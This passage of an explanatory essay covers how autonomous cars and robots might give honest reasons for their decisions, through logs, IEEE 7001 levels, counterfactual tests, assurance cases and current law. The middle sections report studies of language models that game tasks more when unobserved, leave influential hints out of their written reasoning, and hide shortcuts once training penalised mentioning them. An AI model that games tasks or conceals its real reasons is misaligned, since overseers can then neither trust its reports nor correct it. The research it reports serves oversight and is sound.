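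The draft is a first version for comment, and it has two serious gaps. First, the fields for sensor readings, movements, and the robot's decision and its reason are all optional, so a robot could comply with a log that holds little more than times and checksums. Second, the checksums reveal accidental damage but not deliberate tampering, because anyone who alters an entry can compute a new one. A manufacturer facing a lawsuit has a motive to alter its log, so cars would need a stronger safeguard, such as a copy held by an outside body.

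A car may also overwrite its log before anyone asks to see it. A crash can trigger the car to save the log, but passing close to a cyclist may not, and the cyclist may complain a week later. Storing logs for longer would help the cyclist but would also keep more footage of people in the street who never agreed to be filmed. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* leaves open how much data to keep, how often to record it and how to protect privacy.

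Even a perfect log proves only that the car recorded a reason at the time, which means the maker did not make it up after the complaint. But if a language model in the car wrote the reason, it may have had nothing to do with why the car passed.

### Levels of transparency

A broader standard, IEEE 7001, comes from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. IEEE (2021) describes it as setting levels of transparency that people can measure and test. It covers automated vehicles, care robots and chatbots, among others. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain the draft, which has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Two of the scales, as they apply to robots, run as follows:

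| Level | For accident investigators | For users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident | A manual |
| 2 | A timed log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements | An interactive simulation of the robot |
| 3 | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions | A "why did you just do that?" function |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | A "what would you do if…?" function |
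| 5 | Tools for visualising the log | Not defined |

At level 3, an investigator would learn that the car decided to pass, and at level 4 that it did so because the lane was empty. The cyclist is neither an investigator nor a user, so the scale for the public applies. It begins by requiring a machine to identify itself as autonomous, then adds warnings and information about the data it collects. The cyclist, who perhaps has the best claim to the car's reasons, would therefore have to get them through an investigator or a lawyer.

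A machine complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a car with a good manual would qualify. Winfield and colleagues warn that the word "compliant" alone would mislead people, and want assessors to report a level for each group. They also want the required level to depend on the risks. Their fictional hospital cleaning robot needs only level 3 for investigators because it has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, a car that learns to drive from data and can kill people needs at least level 4.

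The draft defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a machine's behaviour, in a form the recipient can understand. This only requires an explanation, so a car could get the top score on every scale while acting on indefensible reasons. The drafters also disagreed about whether a machine should interpret its own log for people, because doing so could introduce errors or bias.

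### Changing a fact to see whether the choice changes

A counterfactual test checks whether a stated reason made a difference. Engineers rerun the decision with one fact changed and everything else the same. If the maker says that the car passed because the lane was empty, they add a van to the lane. They should also change facts that the maker left out, such as the passenger's lateness. Software that involves chance may choose differently from one run to the next, so they need many runs of each scene. The results might look like this:

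| Scene (invented figures) | Passes in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 96 |
| With a van in the opposite lane | 2 |
| With a passenger who is not late | 31 |

The maker's account would then be true but incomplete. The car hardly ever passed when a van was coming, but in most runs it also would not have passed if its passenger had been on time. A cyclist who hears only about the empty lane would wrongly expect the car to pass whenever the lane is empty, even when its passenger is on time.

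The same method could reveal whether the care robot that went to Mr Hill before Mrs Lee favours men. Engineers can swap the patients' sexes and keep their needs the same. If the robot then goes to Mrs Lee first, need did not decide the order.

Testers can misread the results when a machine has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose a car stays behind a cyclist because of both an oncoming van and a blind bend. If testers remove the van, the car still waits because of the bend, and they may wrongly conclude that it ignores vans. To avoid this mistake, they have to change facts in combination. Ten facts that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, so testers will usually have to choose the most important combinations.

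The altered scene must also be realistic. A van that engineers have pasted into the camera image may look unlike anything in the network's training data, and the car may brake because the image is strange. Engineers can check for this by adding a similar van where it should make no difference, such as in a driveway. If the car brakes for that one too, the first result is only weak evidence about how the car responds to oncoming traffic.

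Researchers have also used counterfactual tests to study machines' motives. *Why do models task game* examines language models that earn credit for a task without really doing it. How often one of them, DeepSeek v4 Pro, did this depended on its beliefs about whether anyone was overseeing it, how capable the grader was, and whether partial success would earn points. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that the model was following a crude habit, since such a habit would not vary with the chance of getting caught.

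### Whether reasoning models report what moved them

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Several studies have tested whether this working is an accurate record of their reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

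Some of the hints suggested that the model had obtained the answer without authorisation. Claude mentioned these hints 41% of the time and R1 only 19%, so the models often left out the facts that an overseer would most want to know. Reasoning that omitted the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that admitted it, so length was not a sign of full disclosure.

Another study from 2025 seems far more reassuring. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether A is larger than B and whether B is larger than A. A model that regularly answers yes to both, with plausible reasoning each time, must be rationalising at least one of the answers. The rate of such rationalisation was 13% in GPT-4o mini and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

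Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did badly on one test of faithfulness and almost perfectly on the other. The results are compatible, because a model can omit a hint without contradicting itself. But a manufacturer could not honestly advertise a model as "99.96% faithful" based on one test. A regulator would have to specify which kinds of hidden influence matter and test for those.

How much to trust a model's written reasoning also depends on whether the model needs to write it out. A model can follow a hint without writing any steps. In a 2025 study from Google DeepMind, Scott Emmons and colleagues found that models had much more trouble hiding their reasoning when a task was too hard to do without written steps. A car's decision to pass a cyclist is probably more like following a hint, since networks can drive without producing any text. If so, the text explaining that decision deserves less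 trust than the written steps of a long calculation.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages do not apply to the models of late 2026, but anyone with access to a newer model can repeat the tests on it.

### What happens when training penalises the wording

A company that finds embarrassing reasons in a model's reasoning may be tempted to train the model not to write them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that did something similar by accident. The run penalised a model for taking shortcuts that earned a high score without doing the task properly, but the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became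 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the wording had become. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts over a period at the start, 11 of them silently. If the total rose by 26%, it took 126 over an equal period at the end, about 46 of them silently. Anyone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement, although the number of silent shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

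In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the silence. It was a small run that did not contribute to any product, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

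If regulators objected to written reasons that mentioned the passenger's lateness, a carmaker could deliberately train its model to stop mentioning it, and the car might still pass cyclists because the passenger was late. Regulators would do better to run counterfactual tests on the driving itself and keep the test scenes secret from the carmaker. A model trained on those scenes might learn to pass the test without changing how it drives elsewhere.

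### An ethics assurance case for driving past a school

Once people know the reasons for a car's decision, they can ask whether those reasons were good enough. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander suggest organising the answer as an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement. Safety engineers already use such arguments to defend their decisions to regulators, and Menon and Alexander extend them to ethics. Developers would have to define the car's ethical requirements, translate them into technical requirements without losing their intent, show that the car meets them, and watch for conflicting behaviour after release.

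A "risk profile" links ethics to engineering by describing how the makers trade one risk against another. In another version of the paper, Menon and Alexander list ten risk profiles, including two kinds of fairness. Suppose pedestrians face a risk of 10 units and passengers a risk of 4, and engineers can remove 4 units in all. "Fairness in improvement" takes 2 from each group, leaving 8 and 2. "Fairness in outcome" takes all 4 from the pedestrians, leaving 6 and 4. The total is 10 either way, so both would satisfy a law that only requires makers to reduce total risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Menon and Alexander think the makers owe the public an account of which they chose.

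A short case for a car that passes stopped vehicles near a school, as the Waymo car did in Santa Monica, might look like this:

| Step | What the maker claims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical requirement | Near schools at drop-off time, children's safety comes before passengers' time | Traffic law, public consultation |
| Risk profile | The maker accepts longer journeys and more unnecessary braking in return for fewer and slower collisions with children | Published estimates of the delay and the injuries prevented |
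| Design decision | The car passes stopped vehicles there at 10 mph or less | The design specification |
| Performance | The car keeps to this speed and can stop for a child who steps out | Simulations, track tests and driving logs |
| After release | The maker finds and corrects failures | Reviews of near misses and of changes around schools |

A critic can object to any row. The ethical requirement leaves out playgrounds, where children also run into the road. The consultation may have included parents but not the drivers who will queue behind the car. Menon and Alexander require a car to behave as the public would reasonably expect in each setting, but the public's expectations may be unjust.

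The step from the risk profile to 10 mph is easier to challenge, because the profile doesn't determine that speed. The braking distance of 1.4 metres from 10 mph assumes a dry road. If a wet road halves the grip, the car needs about 2.9 metres. A maker that tested only on dry tracks has not shown that the car can stop in time for a child in the rain, and may need to set a lower speed for wet mornings.

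The performance evidence can also be weaker than it looks. Even if the car avoids the child in all 1,000 simulated cases, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Driving logs might show that the car always slowed down where its map marked a school, but they would not show that the map was missing a new school. Waymo's trouble with school buses suggests that a maker can find a fault and release a correction, and still have to find out whether it works.

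Motives are harder to check. Menon and Alexander let developers record selfish aims, such as avoiding the bad publicity of being the first company whose car injures a child. They observe that such an aim may lead to acceptable behaviour even if it is a poor ethical reason. But few companies would put such an aim in writing, and an honest statement of the trade-off is more useful to an injured child's parents because they can compare it with how the car behaves.

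The method's biggest danger is that a company writes the case to confirm what it already believes. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the most important dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. An ethics case is even more open to this bias because, as Menon and Alexander concede, whether a car is ethical will always be partly a subjective judgement. They had not yet tried the method on a working vehicle. Someone outside the company should have the job of looking for evidence against each claim.

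An assurance case also defends a design rather than a particular manoeuvre. If a car hits a child at 10 mph, the maker still has to use the log to show that the car was following the design and that the conditions the design assumed were present.

### What the law asks for

The law on automated driving mostly concerns performance. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The Act requires ministers to publish safety principles aimed at making such cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making the roads safer overall. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

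This standard is higher than that of the average driver in Waymo's comparison. The Act leaves a more precise definition of "careful and competent" to the safety principles. It also allows the government to require data from companies, and creates inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent others, without assigning blame. But it does not give an injured cyclist a right to learn why the car pulled out.

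UN Regulation 157, which many countries apply, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. It requires them to avoid any collision that a competent and careful driver could have avoided. In one of its models, such a driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk when another vehicle cuts in, and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. A car at 60 km/h travels about 19 metres in that time. Manufacturers can test a car against this model precisely, but the model only reacts to danger, and much of being careful near a school is slowing down before any child appears.

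Regulation 157 also requires a recorder that logs events such as the system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, or an emergency manoeuvre. It can record that the system switched off because the driver took the wheel, but it need not record why the car chose one path over another. This falls well short of level 4 on the IEEE 7001 scale for investigators.

A UN working party approved a draft of a much wider regulation on automated driving in January 2026 and submitted it for adoption that June. The draft requires manufacturers to back their safety claims with a safety case and to monitor their cars in use. Manufacturers must therefore give reasons, but those reasons concern the design's safety and go to the authorities that approve it.

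The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving individuals a right to reasons. Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation if an organisation has used certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on them. The organisation must clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. These systems include those used for hiring, welfare benefits and creditworthiness. Self-driving cars fall under separate vehicle rules, so the cyclist could not use Article 86.

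Under the Act, this right would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties on the makers and users of such systems, including automatic logging, to December 2027 at the latest. The postponement would not cover Article 86 itself. A right to an explanation is less useful without a log, because the organisation may be unable to find out what its system did.

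EU data protection law goes further in requiring an explanation to match how the decision was actually made. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is the kind of answer a counterfactual test provides.

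| Rule | Performance it requires | Reasons it requires |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least the safety of careful and competent drivers | None for single manoeuvres, but data for regulators and inspectors |
| UN Regulation 157 | Avoiding collisions that a competent and careful driver could avoid | A log of key events, without reasons for the chosen path |
| Draft UN regulation of 2026 | Safety across automated driving generally | A safety case for the authorities |
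| EU AI Act, Article 86 | None in this article | The AI's role and the main elements of a decision, for the person affected |

Even Article 86 requires an explanation, not a justification. A bank can truthfully tell an applicant that it refused a loan because of their postcode, and the applicant must then use another law, such as a ban on discrimination, to argue that this is a bad reason. The cyclist is worse off, since none of these rules entitles them to the car's reason. Without opening every manoeuvre to dispute, lawmakers could require cars to log the reasons for their decisions and let anyone injured by a car ask an independent investigator to rerun the decision and report which factors determined it.
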